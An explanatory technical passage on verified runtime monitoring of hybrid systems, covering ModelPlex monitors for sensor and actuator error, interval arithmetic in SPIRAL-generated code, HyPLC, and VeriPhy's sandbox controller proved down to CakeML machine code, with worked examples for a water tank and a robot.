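Then J holds in the real state after the round. Because the monitor passed, the model has a run that connects the two readings, perhaps with the wrong speed. Contraction safety applies to that run too, so at its end J holds for every speed near the new reading, including the true speed.

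Contraction safety makes the controller more cautious. In the water tank, suppose the maximum level is 1, the level sensor can be wrong by 0.05, and readings are 2 seconds apart. If the sensor reads 0.5, the true level may be 0.55. After the inflow, the next reading may be 0.05 above the true level, and the invariant must hold for levels up to 0.05 above that reading. The controller therefore has to reserve a total of 0.15 for sensor error, which lowers the largest permitted flow from 0.25 to 0.175.

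The theorem also depends on the error bound. Mitsch and Platzer assume that the sensor's error never exceeds it and leave faults and outliers to other software that combines readings from several sensors. A manufacturer can state a bound for a speedometer, but finding one for a neural network that interprets camera images is much harder.

### Drift that no single pair reveals

A monitor that compares each reading only with the previous one can be slow to detect drift. Mitsch and Platzer illustrate this with an intruder whose speed should stay at 0.5 and is measured with an error of at most 0.1. The speed starts to drift at the sixth time step, but the monitor raises no alarm until the eighth, when a reading differs from the previous one by more than 0.2.

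The undetected error can grow without limit. Each new reading may move by 2Δ more than the model predicts, which adds up to 2Δn over n steps. The true value may also differ by Δ from both the first and the last reading, so the total is 2Δ(n + 1). With Δ = 0.1, that allows a drift of 2.2 after ten steps, more than four times the intruder's speed. A controller that kept enough distance to allow for this error could hardly move.

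The remedy is to remember which true values are still possible. Suppose the sensor reads 0.45, 0.58 and 0.70 in turn:

| Reading | Speeds within 0.1 of it | Speeds that fit all readings so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.35 to 0.55 | 0.35 to 0.55 |
| 0.58 | 0.48 to 0.68 | 0.48 to 0.55 |
| 0.70 | 0.60 to 0.80 | none |

Consecutive readings differ by 0.13 and 0.12, so both pairs pass the pairwise check. But if the speed is constant, the first two readings put it between 0.48 and 0.55, while the third puts it at 0.60 or more. Either the intruder has changed speed or the sensor has exceeded its error bound, and in both cases the proof no longer applies.

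The computer doesn't have to store all the readings to find this out. A rolling state estimator keeps two numbers, l and u, which say how far below and above the current reading the true value can lie. With l₀, u₀ and v̂₀ from the previous cycle, the update for a constant speed is:

```
l = max(−Δ, v̂₀ − v̂ + l₀)
u = min( Δ, v̂₀ − v̂ + u₀)
```

After the reading of 0.58, l is −0.1 and u is −0.03, which gives a range from 0.48 to 0.55. After the reading of 0.70, l is −0.1 and u is −0.15. The lower bound, 0.60, is then above the upper bound, 0.55, so no possible speed remains. For a quantity that changes, such as a position, the update also adds the change the model predicts.

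The range never widens, and it usually shrinks because sensor errors vary. If the intruder keeps a constant speed and the sensor error stays within its bound, the range always contains the true speed and the estimator causes no false alarm. Drift can still go undetected because of sensor errors, but for a quantity assumed constant it can do so only up to 4Δ, however many readings follow.

The theorem for this monitor resembles the pairwise one but uses the range from l to u instead of the full error bound. The invariant then has to hold for fewer possible values, so the controller can keep a smaller margin as the estimate improves.

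### Actuators that miss their target

An actuator can also introduce an error, such as when a wheel slips or a valve lets through slightly more water than commanded. Mitsch and Platzer model this by adding a step between the controller and the plant. After the controller chooses u, this step replaces it with an arbitrary ũ that differs from u by at most a stated bound, and the plant runs with ũ.

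The computer can't measure ũ directly, but it can compare the effect it commanded with the effect it observes. *Runtime model validation for partially-observable hybrid systems* (2021), a US patent on the method, includes this comparison in its claims. The monitor checks whether some disturbance within the bound explains the observed step. If the safety proof covers all such disturbances and the check passes, the loop invariant still holds.

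For the tank, let δ be the largest difference between the ordered and the actual flow. The exact equation x⁺ = x + f⁺·t⁺ then becomes a range:

`x + (f⁺ − δ)·t⁺ ≤ x⁺ ≤ x + (f⁺ + δ)·t⁺`

With δ = 0.05, a previous level of 0.5 and a flow of 0.2 for 2 seconds, the monitor accepts any level from 0.8 to 1.0, including the 0.95 that the exact monitor rejected.

A real disturbance fluctuates during the cycle. In their 2016 article, Mitsch and Platzer had already shown that the monitor only has to look for its average, because a constant disturbance of that size would lead to the same level. They also combined several errors in one tank model. The level sensor may be wrong by u, the actual inflow may be up to d times the ordered one, and the controller's clock may run slow by a fraction c. If the sensor reads x_s, the largest permitted flow is

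`(m − x_s − u)·(1 − c) / (d·ε)`

For a reading of 0.5 with u = 0.05, d = 1.1 and c = 0.05, the limit falls from 0.25 to about 0.19. A check derived from this model triggers the fallback only when deviations are larger than expected.

### Looking one cycle ahead

A prediction monitor handles disturbance differently. The safety proof keeps the ideal physics, and only the runtime check allows for a deviation. Mitsch and Platzer define it by the formula

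`⟨ctrl⟩(x = x⁺ ∧ Q ∧ [disturbed plant]J)`

where x again stands for all the variables involved, Q is the evolution domain and J is the loop invariant. The diamond asks whether the modelled controller could have issued this command. The box requires J to hold after every motion of the disturbed plant, which for the tank is

`t := 0; {f − δ ≤ x′ ≤ f + δ, t′ = 1 & t ≤ ε ∧ x ≥ 0}`

In the worst case the level rises at rate f + δ for the full time ε. It stays within the maximum m if x + (f + δ)·ε ≤ m, so the controller's upper limit becomes

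`f ≤ (m − x)/ε − δ`

At level 0.5, with m = 1, ε = 2 and δ = 0.05, the limit is 0.2. The prediction monitor therefore rejects the flow of 0.25 that made the disturbed tank overflow, and does so before the valves move. When the tank is full, the limit is −δ, so the controller must drain the tank at least as fast as the disturbance can fill it.

The correctness theorem assumes that the ideal model is proved safe with invariant J and that J holds before the controller acts. If the command then passes the monitor, J holds throughout the next motion, including between readings, for up to ε and for any disturbance within the bound. The additional proof is easier than a safety proof for a disturbed model because it concerns a single round and needs no new loop invariant.

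A person still had to carry out 31 of the 135 proof steps to derive the tank's prediction monitor with the older KeYmaera 3 software. The monitor had 43 operators, compared with 20 for the tank's controller monitor.

All of this requires some bound δ. Without one, the level could be 0.5 at one reading and above the rim a hundredth of a second later. More frequent readings would not help, because a fast enough inflow can overfill the tank in any interval, however short. The same problem arises when a program computes which states a system can reach by evaluating its motion at individual points. The program can limit its error only if there is a known bound on how fast the quantities can change. Without a bound, the model monitor still detects deviations at the readings, and the fallback can start at the earliest opportunity, but there is no guarantee that it will start early enough.

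### What the fallback can still put right

The computer can discard a bad command before it has any effect, but it can detect a physical deviation only after it has happened. The 2018 paper by Mitsch and Platzer has a theorem for each case. In both theorems, a fallback is any program whose results all pass the controller monitor.

For a rejected command, the theorem assumes that J is a loop invariant of the model, that J holds in the current state and that the command has not yet had any physical effect. The computer discards the command and runs the fallback from the same state. J then holds after any motion of the modelled plant.

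In the theorem for physical deviations, J holds in the first of three consecutive states, the step to the second passes the model monitor, and the step to the third fails it. If the fallback acts from the second state and the plant then follows the model, J holds afterwards.

But the computer can detect the failure only when it reads the third state. In the simulated tank, the disturbance began at second 12 and the monitor reported it at second 14. The theorem guarantees that draining from second 12 would have worked, but not that draining from second 14 will. It does show that the monitor reports a deviation at the first reading where anyone could notice it, and that the system was still recoverable one step earlier.

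The prediction monitor closes this gap for bounded deviations. If the command at second 12 passed with δ = 0.05 and the real disturbance was no larger, J still holds at second 14, so the fallback starts from a state that the theorem for rejected commands covers. If the disturbance may continue, the fallback has to pass the prediction monitor as well. Draining at −1 passes at every permitted level if δ is at most 1. With a larger disturbance, even the fully open outlet could not keep a full tank from overflowing.

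### How large the new monitors are

Sensor error makes a monitor longer. After the prover has decomposed the program, the formula still contains "there is" quantifiers for the unknown true values. In the exact tank monitor, the readings supplied the values for such quantifiers, but here no reading gives the true speed, so quantifier elimination has to remove the quantifiers. The computation this requires rises steeply with the size of the formula.

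KeYmaera X therefore breaks the formula into smaller pieces first. A controller has several branches, such as flying straight or in a circle, and KeYmaera X can move the quantifier "there is" into each branch separately. Most conditions within a branch mention only measured quantities, so they can stay outside the quantifier. The eliminator then works on a few short formulas instead of one long one.

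Mitsch and Platzer derived model monitors for the aircraft and for four systems from earlier projects. For four of the five models, this table gives the number of operators in the monitors, and the results of simulations with sensor error:

| Model | Original | With sensor error, before elimination | With sensor error, final | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water tank | 19 | 35 | 100 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
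| Two aircraft | 46 | 102 | 169 | 1 | 0.81 |
| Train control | 74 | 137 | 206 | 1 | 0.98 |
| Road traffic | 197 | 208 | 877 | not simulated | not simulated |

Precision is the share of alarms that were justified, and recall is the share of violations that raised an alarm. The aircraft monitor gave no false alarms but missed about a fifth of the violations. Some misses are unavoidable because the monitor has to accept any deviation that sensor error could explain. These figures come from only five runs of 15 steps each, so they are a rough indication at best.

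Actuator disturbance had a more varied effect. It lengthened the tank's monitor from 19 to 30 operators and the road traffic monitor from 197 to 803, but slightly shortened the aircraft monitor.

For the variants with sensor error, checking the safety proof and deriving the monitor took 4 seconds for the tank, 11 for the train and 108 for road traffic. The fifth model, a ground robot, took about 32 minutes in all, 19 of them for quantifier elimination. Its formula had 513 operators before elimination and 10,980 afterwards, because the attempt to simplify the result did not finish. The final monitors contain no quantifiers, so a computer can evaluate even the robot's by plain arithmetic.

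## A ground robot and a car: evaluating real-number checks in machine arithmetic

The proofs behind a monitor formula are about real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits. An onboard computer usually works with floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits (about 16 significant decimal digits in the common double-precision format), and it rounds the result of every operation to fit. This rounding can make a correct monitor formula give the wrong verdict.

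In double precision, neighbouring numbers around 10¹⁶ are 2 apart, so the computer rounds 10¹⁶ + 1 to 10¹⁶ and evaluates 10¹⁶ + 1 ≤ 10¹⁶ as true. In a safety check, this error would let an unsafe action pass. The computer makes the opposite error with 0.1 + 0.2 ≤ 0.3, which it evaluates as false. None of these three fractions has a finite binary expansion, so the computer rounds them, and the rounded sum is slightly larger than the rounded 0.3. In a safety check, this error would cause a false alarm.

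A rounding error in the sixteenth digit rarely matters to a machine whose sensors are accurate to a centimetre. But errors add up in long formulas, such as the ground robot's monitor that accounts for sensor error. Subtracting two large, almost equal numbers can also magnify these errors, because the leading digits cancel and much of what remains may be rounding error.

### Intervals and three verdicts

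Interval arithmetic replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound that are guaranteed to contain the true real value. To keep this guarantee, the computer rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up:

`[a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c rounded down, b + d rounded up]`

A comparison of two intervals then has three possible verdicts. For "left ≤ right" they are:

- true, if the upper bound of the left side is at most the lower bound of the right side
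- false, if the lower bound of the left side is greater than the upper bound of the right side
- unknown, in all other cases

The sum 10¹⁶ + 1 becomes the interval from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁶ + 2. Its lower end equals the right side of the inequality, so the verdict is unknown, as it is for 0.1 + 0.2 ≤ 0.3. A monitor has to treat "unknown" as a failure, so intervals prevent the unsafe pass but not the false alarm.

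Bohrer and colleagues proved that the verdicts "true" and "false" are reliable in their version of interval arithmetic, which uses 32-bit whole numbers. If the verdict on a formula is "true" or "false", the formula has that truth value for all real numbers in the intervals.

A formula can be true or false even when part of it is unknown. "A and B" is false if A is false, and "A or B" is true if A is true, whatever B is. The negation of an unknown formula is unknown, so the computer has to keep "unknown" as a separate value until it has evaluated the whole formula. If it replaced "unknown" with "false" before applying a "not", the result would be "true", and an action could pass the check without justification.

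### The robot's stopping distance

Franchetti, Low and colleagues, in *High-Assurance SPIRAL* (2017), generated code for the monitor of a ground robot that must not hit anything while it is moving. Obstacles may move too, in any direction, at up to a speed V. The robot may always brake, and if it is already standing still it may stay there. To choose a new acceleration or a new curve, it has to pass a distance check:

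`‖p − o‖ > v²/(2b) + V·v/b + (A/b + 1)·(A·ε²/2 + ε·(v + V))`

The left side is the distance between the robot at p and the obstacle at o, measured as the larger of the two coordinate differences. On the right, v²/(2b) is the distance the robot needs to stop from speed v with braking power b, and V·v/b is how far the obstacle can travel in that time. The last term is there because the robot may accelerate at up to A for time ε before its controller runs again.

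Suppose v = 1 and V = 0.5 metres per second, b = 2 and A = 1 metres per second squared, and ε = 0.02 seconds. The right side is then exactly 0.5453 metres. To make the rounding visible, suppose also that the computer keeps only two decimal places:

| Expression | Exact value | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| v²/(2b) + V·v/b | 0.5 | 0.50 to 0.50 |
| A·ε²/2 | 0.0002 | 0.00 to 0.01 |
| A·ε²/2 + ε·(v + V) | 0.0302 | 0.03 to 0.04 |
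| the same, times A/b + 1 | 0.0453 | 0.04 to 0.06 |
| whole right side | 0.5453 | 0.54 to 0.56 |

An obstacle 0.543 metres away is too close, but one 0.549 metres away is far enough. The computer stores both distances as the interval from 0.54 to 0.55, which overlaps the interval for the right side, so the check returns "unknown" in both cases. If the check treated "unknown" as a pass, the robot could accelerate towards the closer obstacle.

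The intervals make the check more cautious. It passes only when the distance is at least 0.57 metres, about 2.5 centimetres more than the formula requires. In double precision, the extra distance would be far smaller than an atom. The difference becomes noticeable when a processor keeps few digits, or when an engineer also uses the intervals to represent sensor error.

Braking is always possible because the monitor joins its conditions for braking, standing still and accelerating with "or". A proposal to brake therefore passes even if the result of the distance check is unknown.

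### What makes intervals wide

The product of two intervals runs from the smallest to the largest of the four products of their bounds, rounded outwards. Multiplication can increase uncertainty. A speed between 9.9 and 10.1 has an uncertainty of 0.2, but its square lies between 98.01 and 102.01, an uncertainty of 4.

Division can produce a wide interval when the divisor may be close to zero. At 1 metre per second, a robot whose braking power b is between 0.5 and 2.5 needs between 0.2 and 1 metre to stop. If the interval for b contains 0, the quotient has no upper bound and the check cannot return true. For positive b, an engineer can avoid dividing by rewriting the check d > v²/(2b) as 2bd > v².

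Multiplication and division magnify existing uncertainty, and interval arithmetic can add spurious uncertainty when a variable occurs more than once. If x lies between 1 and 2, interval arithmetic puts x − x between −1 and 1, because it treats the two occurrences as independent. For the same reason, it cannot confirm x ≤ x + y when y lies between 0 and 1. The left side is between 1 and 2 and the right side between 1 and 3, so the verdict is "unknown", although the inequality always holds. (Bohrer and colleagues give the verdict as "true", but their comparison rule yields "unknown".) Rewriting the inequality as 0 ≤ y solves the problem. In the robot's formula, v occurs three times on the right, but the repetition does not widen the upper bound, because every term grows with v and all three therefore reach their maximum at the same speed.

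Equations are harder to satisfy than inequalities in interval arithmetic, because an equation evaluates to true only if both sides are the same single number. The water tank's exact condition x⁺ = x + f⁺·t⁺ would almost never evaluate to true, even with perfect sensors and valves. The version that allows for an inaccurate valve replaces the equation with two inequalities, which also leave room for rounding. The robot's monitor also contains an equation, which requires the new turning rate times the new curve radius to equal the speed.

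### From the formula to processor instructions

SPIRAL is a program generator that researchers first built to produce fast code for signal processing. It rewrites a mathematical expression step by step until the expression is a program. For the robot's distance check, the steps are:

1. SPIRAL takes the inequality as a comparison between a polynomial in v and a distance. The polynomial is a₂v² + a₁v + a₀, with a₂ = 1/(2b), a₁ = V/b + ε(A/b + 1) and a₀ = (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εV).
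2. It breaks these objects down into basic operations on lists of numbers, such as applying a function to every entry or adding up all entries.
3. It turns the operations into loops and merges loops where it can. For example, it multiplies pairs of numbers and adds up the products in one pass instead of two.
4. It translates the result into a simple program that still calculates with real numbers.
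5. It replaces every operation with its interval version and writes C code that uses the processor's vector instructions, which calculate both bounds at once.
6. A C compiler produces the machine code.

All divisions are now in the three coefficients, which stay constant while the robot drives. The generated program takes these coefficients as precomputed inputs and widens each by one step of double precision, so they must be accurate to within one step. The program also returns an error code if the processor reports an overflow, a division by zero or an invalid operation.

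The position and speed readings are 32-bit floating-point numbers with about seven significant digits, and the program also widens them by one step in each direction. For a coordinate of 10 metres, a step is about a micrometre. In a map system with coordinates of 5 million metres, it would be half a metre, and the monitor would require about one extra metre of distance. Measuring positions from a nearby point keeps the step small.

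The distance check takes about 100 processor cycles, or 28 nanoseconds, on a 3.6 GHz Intel Core i7. A controller that runs every 20 milliseconds would spend little more than a millionth of that interval on the check. Franchetti and colleagues give no timings for the robot's or the car's own computer, and the program they print contains only the distance inequality, not the rest of the monitor.

### Which steps were proved

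KeYmaera X derives the monitor formula by proof. Franchetti and colleagues rely on mathematical arguments that each of SPIRAL's rewriting rules preserves the meaning of the expression. They work through several of these arguments by hand and note that a proof assistant such as Coq could check them. SPIRAL records which rules it applied, and this record is evidence that the code matches the formula, provided the software implements the rules correctly.

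The last step can use CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness. CompCert optimises less than commercial compilers, but SPIRAL can do much of the optimisation beforehand. In one test, unrolling a loop before compilation made the code 3.5 times as fast. However, CompCert would need to support Intel's vector instructions before it could compile the printed monitor.

Bohrer and colleagues conclude that the verification is not end-to-end. In their view, SPIRAL's rules transform expressions without a formal account of what a hybrid system means, so the rules can't prove that the transition to interval arithmetic or to machine code is correct. A small discrepancy supports their point, since the printed program uses ≥ where the formula has >. The difference is harmless because the widened bounds always lie strictly outside the true values, but a complete proof would have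 had to include that argument.

### Correct arithmetic on false readings

The generated monitor ran on the Landshark, a small military robot, and on an American-built car in demonstrations for a research programme of the US defence agency DARPA. The monitor stopped a malicious operator from driving the vehicles into obstacles. An attacker then sent the Landshark false GPS signals, and it ran over a traffic cone because the monitor had evaluated its formula on the wrong position.

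Franchetti and colleagues responded by adding a second check, which compares the GPS position with the distance measured at the wheels and triggers the emergency brake when the average difference becomes too large. With it, the Landshark stopped in time. Such statistical checks take time to detect small errors. In tests on another robot, one of the four wheel sensors gave readings that were too low. The check detected the fault in 2.8 seconds when the readings were half the true distance, but took more than six minutes when they were 95 percent of it.

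### C code straight from KeYmaera X

KeYmaera X can also generate C code directly, which is easier to build into existing software. Müller, Mitsch and colleagues describe the translation as "systematic but not verified" and intend it for testing and debugging (*A Component-based Hybrid Systems Verification and Implementation Tool in KeYmaera X*, 2019). Where the model allows a choice, the code tries the branches in order until one succeeds, restoring the earlier state before each new attempt.

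Müller and colleagues translate real numbers into floating-point numbers to keep the code readable, and acknowledge that this is unsound. Their listings use C's `long double` type, which on many PCs has a few more digits than double precision. On such a machine, 10¹⁶ + 1 ≤ 10¹⁶ correctly evaluates to false, but 10²⁰ + 1 ≤ 10²⁰ still wrongly evaluates to true. For provable safety, they refer readers to VeriPhy.

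KeYmaera X's documentation, *package codegen*, lists generators for monitors, controllers and a sandbox that switches to a fallback when a monitor fails. It includes no guarantee about rounding. One option generates code for GNU MPFR, a library that calculates with as many digits as the programmer chooses. More digits make a wrong verdict less likely, but without interval arithmetic the program still can't detect one. Another option has "Interval" in its name but is described as "NOT interval arithmetic".

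### Installing the proved controller itself

A monitor leaves the installed controller unchanged and checks its output. *HyPLC* (Garcia, Mitsch and Platzer, 2019) instead translates the proved controller into Structured Text, a programming language for the industrial computers that run waterworks, power plants and railways. These computers read inputs, run the program and set outputs in a fixed cycle, which corresponds closely to one round of a dL model. HyPLC also translates existing Structured Text into a hybrid program, to which an engineer adds the physics before attempting a safety proof.

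They tried both directions on the first stage of a water treatment testbed. A valve lets raw water into one tank, and a pump moves it on to another. The existing program closed the inlet valve when the water reached a fixed level, without considering how fast it was flowing in. KeYmaera X found that either tank could overflow and that the pump could drain the first one too far. The corrected program closes the inlet valve if

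`f₁ > (H − x₁)/ε`

where f₁ is the inflow, x₁ the level and H the highest safe level. This is the flow limit of the water tank model, and with similar limits for the pump the proof succeeded. HyPLC then translated the corrected controller back into Structured Text.

Garcia and colleagues compared both programs with four days of recorded data. Out of about 40,000 periods, the recorded valve and pump commands deviated from the original program in 439 and from the corrected one in 238. Many deviations came from the start-up phase or from small overshoots at the switching levels, which the corrected program allows when the flow is slow. The corrected program fits the plant's actual operation better, but the comparison does not test its safety because it never controlled the plant during those four days.

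According to HyPLC's main theorem, the translated program keeps the plant safe if the model is proved safe and the real plant behaves like the modelled one. HyPLC does not generate a monitor to check the plant's behaviour. The theorem also assumes that the program always finishes within its cycle and that the controller's floating-point type, LReal, represents the real numbers exactly. No controller meets the last assumption, and the testbed's original program declares its variables as REAL, a less precise type with only about seven significant digits.

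Garcia and colleagues suggest closing this gap with interval arithmetic, as in VeriPhy. The translation would then need a rule for comparisons that come out "unknown" rather than "true" or "false". The test on the inlet valve is true when there is danger, so the program would have to treat "unknown" as "true" to avoid leaving the valve open.

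## The corridor robot: from a proved model to verified machine code

VeriPhy is a chain of tools that turns a proved dL model into machine code for a sandbox controller, a loop that runs an untrusted controller, checks its commands and replaces the unsafe ones. Bohrer and colleagues wanted a theorem for every step between the model and the processor, to close the gaps that SPIRAL and HyPLC leave. Their main example is a small robot that drives along a corridor and must not hit walls or other obstacles.

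### A robot that may always stop

The robot drives towards the nearest obstacle, at distance d, with a speed v of at most V. Its controller runs at least once every ε seconds:

```
ctrl:   ( (?(d ≥ εV); v := *; ?(0 ≤ v ≤ V))  ∪  v := 0 ); t := 0
plant:  {d′ = −v, t′ = 1 & t ≤ ε}
```

The safety theorem is

`d ≥ 0 ∧ V ≥ 0 ∧ ε ≥ 0 → [(ctrl; plant)*](d ≥ 0)`

The model resembles the trolley's and also assumes instant braking, but its test is stricter. The trolley could pick any speed up to d/T, so it could creep up to the buffer. The robot may drive only if the distance leaves room for a whole cycle at top speed, even if the controller then picks a lower speed. With V = 25 centimetres per second and ε = 220 milliseconds, the threshold εV is 5.5 centimetres. At a distance of 5 centimetres the robot must stop, although at 10 centimetres per second it would cover only 2.2 centimetres before the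 next check.

ModelPlex derives the controller monitor as it did for the water tank:

```
( (d ≥ εV ∧ 0 ≤ v⁺ ≤ V) ∨ v⁺ = 0 )
∧ ε ≥ 0 ∧ V ≥ 0 ∧ t⁺ = 0 ∧ d⁺ = d
```

The two sides of the "or" correspond to the controller's two branches, driving and stopping. The second line checks that the constants make sense, that the controller has reset its stopwatch, and that it has not overwritten the distance. At a distance of 20 centimetres, a command of 25 centimetres per second passes and a command of 30 fails. At 5 centimetres, only a command to stop passes.

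### A plant monitor taken from the proof

A model monitor like the tank's would require the new distance to lie exactly on the predicted trajectory, d⁺ = d − v·t⁺. If the robot starts 20 centimetres away and drives at 25 centimetres per second for 0.2 seconds, the next reading would have to be exactly 15. For the aircraft, Mitsch and Platzer made room for sensor error by adding it to the model. Bohrer and colleagues instead drop the trajectory and check a weaker condition, which KeYmaera X has already used in the safety proof:

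`0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε ∧ d⁺ ≥ v(ε − t⁺)`

The first part is the time limit from the evolution domain. In the second part, v(ε − t⁺) is the distance the robot would still cover if it kept going until the time limit. The robot must therefore always have enough room for the rest of the cycle.

This inequality is an invariant of the motion. At the start, t is 0, so the inequality is d ≥ vε. If the robot drives, the controller's test ensures this because v is at most V. If the robot stops, v is 0 and the inequality only requires d ≥ 0. During the motion, both sides decrease at the same rate v, so the inequality stays true. It also implies safety, because its right side cannot be negative while t ≤ ε and v ≥ 0.

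The safety argument never uses the robot's exact position. A reading that lies off the predicted trajectory but satisfies the inequality therefore leaves the argument intact. After the 0.2 seconds at 25 centimetres per second, the inequality requires only 0.5 centimetres:

| New distance | Possible cause | Exact trajectory | Plant monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 cm | motion as modelled | passes | passes |
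| 14.9 cm | small sensor error | fails | passes |
| 18 cm | obstacle moving away | fails | passes |
| 3 cm | obstacle pushed closer | fails | passes |
| 0.4 cm | obstacle pushed much closer | fails | fails |

At 3 centimetres the robot has not hit anything, and the controller monitor will make it stop in the next cycle. If the robot follows the model exactly, the plant monitor never raises an alarm, because the inequality holds throughout the modelled motion.

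The disadvantage is that the warning comes later. Because the monitor does not use the previous distance, it can't detect a slowly approaching obstacle or a motor that runs too fast until hardly any room is left. Suppose the robot is 6 centimetres from an obstacle and drives towards it at 25 centimetres per second, while the obstacle approaches at 5. After 0.2 seconds the distance is 0 instead of the expected 1 centimetre. The monitor's check fails, but the robot has already touched the obstacle. In a cycle that takes the full 220 milliseconds, the distance condition reduces to d⁺ ≥ 0, which is the safety condition itself. Detecting such a collision in advance would require a prediction monitor with a bound on the obstacle's speed.

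### The sandbox, line by line

VeriPhy combines both monitors and the fallback in a new hybrid program. For the robot it looks like this, with `ctrlMon` for the controller monitor:

```
1   V := *; ε := *; d := *; t := *; ?(d ≥ 0 ∧ V ≥ 0 ∧ ε ≥ 0);
2   ( t⁺ := *; v⁺ := *; d⁺ := d;
3     ( ?ctrlMon  ∪  (t⁺ := 0; v⁺ := 0) );
4     t := t⁺; v := v⁺;
5     d⁺ := *; t⁺ := *;
6     ?(0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε ∧ d⁺ ≥ v(ε − t⁺));
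7     d := d⁺; t := t⁺
    )*
```

Line 1 reads the constants and the first sensor values, then checks the starting condition. The assignments allow any numbers, so one proof covers robots with different top speeds and cycle times.

On line 2 the untrusted controller proposes a speed. The model allows any speed, so the proof doesn't depend on how the controller works. It could be buggy software or a random number generator. The program itself copies the old distance into d⁺, which prevents the controller from supplying a different one.

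Line 3 either confirms that the proposal passes the controller monitor or replaces it with the fallback, a speed of 0. The `∪` permits the fallback even when the proposal would have passed. The proof therefore still applies if a program uses the fallback whenever its arithmetic cannot determine whether the proposal passes.

Line 4 sends the chosen speed to the motors, and line 5 takes the next readings. The robot moves between these two lines, but the sandbox contains no differential equation for this motion. It allows the new readings to be any numbers, and line 6 tests whether they satisfy the plant monitor. This test on measured values replaces the assumption about physics. Line 7 stores the readings for the next cycle.

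The sandbox safety theorem has the same form as the theorem about the original model. If A is the starting condition and S the safety condition, then

`A → [sandbox]S`

is valid. Besides the proved model with its loop invariant J, the theorem needs three facts:

- A command that passes the controller monitor is one that the modelled controller could have given, and it respects the evolution domain.
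- If a command has passed the controller monitor and the next readings pass the plant monitor, J holds again.
- If J holds, the fallback passes the controller monitor.

KeYmaera X proves all three. For the robot, J is essentially d ≥ 0, and a speed of 0 passes the controller monitor at any distance. The fact about new readings has to include the controller monitor because the argument depends on v ≥ 0. If the robot could drive backwards, v(ε − t⁺) would be negative and the plant monitor could accept a negative distance.

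The proof then shows that if J holds at the start of a cycle, it also holds at the end, because the command that reaches the motors has passed the controller monitor in either case and the new readings have passed the plant monitor. Any run that fails the test on line 6 ends there, and the box formula covers only runs that pass. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing after a plant violation, and Bohrer and colleagues describe the fallback as a best effort in that case.

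### From the theorem to the processor

The sandbox still uses real numbers and arbitrary assignments, so no processor can run it directly. Bohrer and colleagues connect it to machine code in several steps:

| Step | Where the proof takes place | What the theorem adds |
|---|---|---|
| Model to sandbox | KeYmaera X | Every run of the sandbox is safe |
| Recheck of the proof | Isabelle/HOL | The sandbox theorem does not depend on KeYmaera X being free of bugs |
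| Real numbers to 32-bit intervals | Isabelle/HOL | Every run with intervals matches a run with real numbers |
| Intervals to CakeML program | HOL4 | What the program does matches a run with intervals |
| CakeML program to machine code | HOL4 | The machine code behaves like the program, unless memory runs out |

The table gives the argument for safety when read from the bottom up. The processor's behavior matches a run of the CakeML program, which matches a run with intervals, which matches a run with real numbers, and every run with real numbers is safe.

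KeYmaera X handles only hybrid programs, so it can't express a statement about 32-bit numbers or about a compiler. Bohrer and colleagues therefore also used Isabelle/HOL and HOL4, two general-purpose proof assistants (programs that check mathematical proofs). According to the slides for their talk, they needed Isabelle/HOL for its libraries for mathematical analysis and machine arithmetic, and HOL4 for its verified CakeML compiler.

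### Rechecking 200,000 proof steps

To move the sandbox theorem into Isabelle/HOL, KeYmaera X exports its proof as a proof term, a complete record of the steps. A checker reads the record and returns the statement that the steps prove, or nothing if a step is wrong. Bohrer and colleagues proved that the checker is sound, meaning that if it accepts a proof term and all the real-arithmetic facts in the proof are true, the statement it returns is true in every state.

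The proof checker builds on an existing formalisation of dL, whose soundness proof ran to about 15,000 lines, and adds about 7,000 more. The additions cover features that practical proofs need, such as arbitrary assignments and systems of several differential equations. A bug in KeYmaera X might still produce a faulty proof, but the checker would reject it. A false safety theorem would get through only if the cores of KeYmaera X and Isabelle/HOL both failed at once.

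The proofs have around 200,000 steps. Tests on shorter proofs suggested that Isabelle/HOL would take days to check one, so Bohrer and colleagues translated the checker's definitions into HOL4 by hand and generated an executable program from them. That program rechecks the robot's proof in 6.5 seconds.

### Whole numbers with a guard against overflow

The next step leaves the sandbox's text unchanged but interprets each variable as an interval whose bounds are 32-bit whole numbers. If the robot's distance is known only to lie between 5 and 6 centimetres, the test d ≥ 5.5 gives "unknown", so the program uses the fallback. A distance between 6 and 7 centimetres passes the test.

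Whole numbers suit the robot because its sensors have a limited range and precision. The software measures time in milliseconds, speed in millimetres per second and distance in micrometres. A millisecond times a millimetre per second is a micrometre, so the threshold becomes 220 × 250 = 55,000 micrometres, with no rounding. The largest distance in the experiments, 75 centimetres, is 750,000 micrometres and needs only 20 of the 32 bits.

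Larger quantities can overflow. A signed 32-bit number can be at most about 2.1 billion, and on ordinary hardware 2 billion plus 2 billion gives −294,967,296. If the right side of d ≥ εV overflowed to a negative number, the check would let the robot drive at any distance. VeriPhy therefore reserves two 32-bit values to represent plus and minus infinity. It computes each operation in 64 bits, where the result always fits, and replaces any result outside the 32-bit range with the appropriate infinity. With plus infinity on the right side, the check cannot pass for any ordinary distance, so the robot stops.

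Adding positive and negative infinity could give any number, so VeriPhy returns an interval with no limit in either direction. Bohrer and colleagues proved such cases one by one. The available Isabelle/HOL libraries lacked the facts they needed, such as that adding two upper bounds always gives an upper bound for the sum, even when the addition overflows.

The proof that the verdicts "true" and "false" are reliable depends on these facts. Bohrer and colleagues then extend the proof from formulas to programs, showing that every run with intervals has a matching run with real numbers. This result applies to all hybrid programs, not just the robot's sandbox, but it assumes that the intervals contain the true sensor values.

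### The CakeML program and its six outside functions

CakeML is a functional programming language based on Standard ML. Its compiler has a machine-checked proof that the compiled code behaves like the source program on several kinds of processor, including the ARM chips in small robots. Bohrer and colleagues write the sandbox as a CakeML function that calls itself once per cycle.

The function reaches the outside world through six external functions. They return the constants, the sensor readings and the untrusted controller's proposal, carry out a command, say whether to stop the loop, and handle a violation. In each cycle the program does the following:

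1. It asks whether to stop, for example because the user has requested it or the battery is low.
2. It gets the untrusted controller's proposal and evaluates the controller monitor.
3. It sends the proposal to the motors if the verdict is "true", and the fallback otherwise.
4. It reads the sensors and evaluates the plant monitor.
5. If that verdict is "true", it stores the readings and begins the next cycle. Otherwise it leaves the loop and reports a plant violation.

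A plant monitor that returns "unknown" therefore counts as violated. After a violation, control returns to the user's code, which may attempt an unverified recovery.

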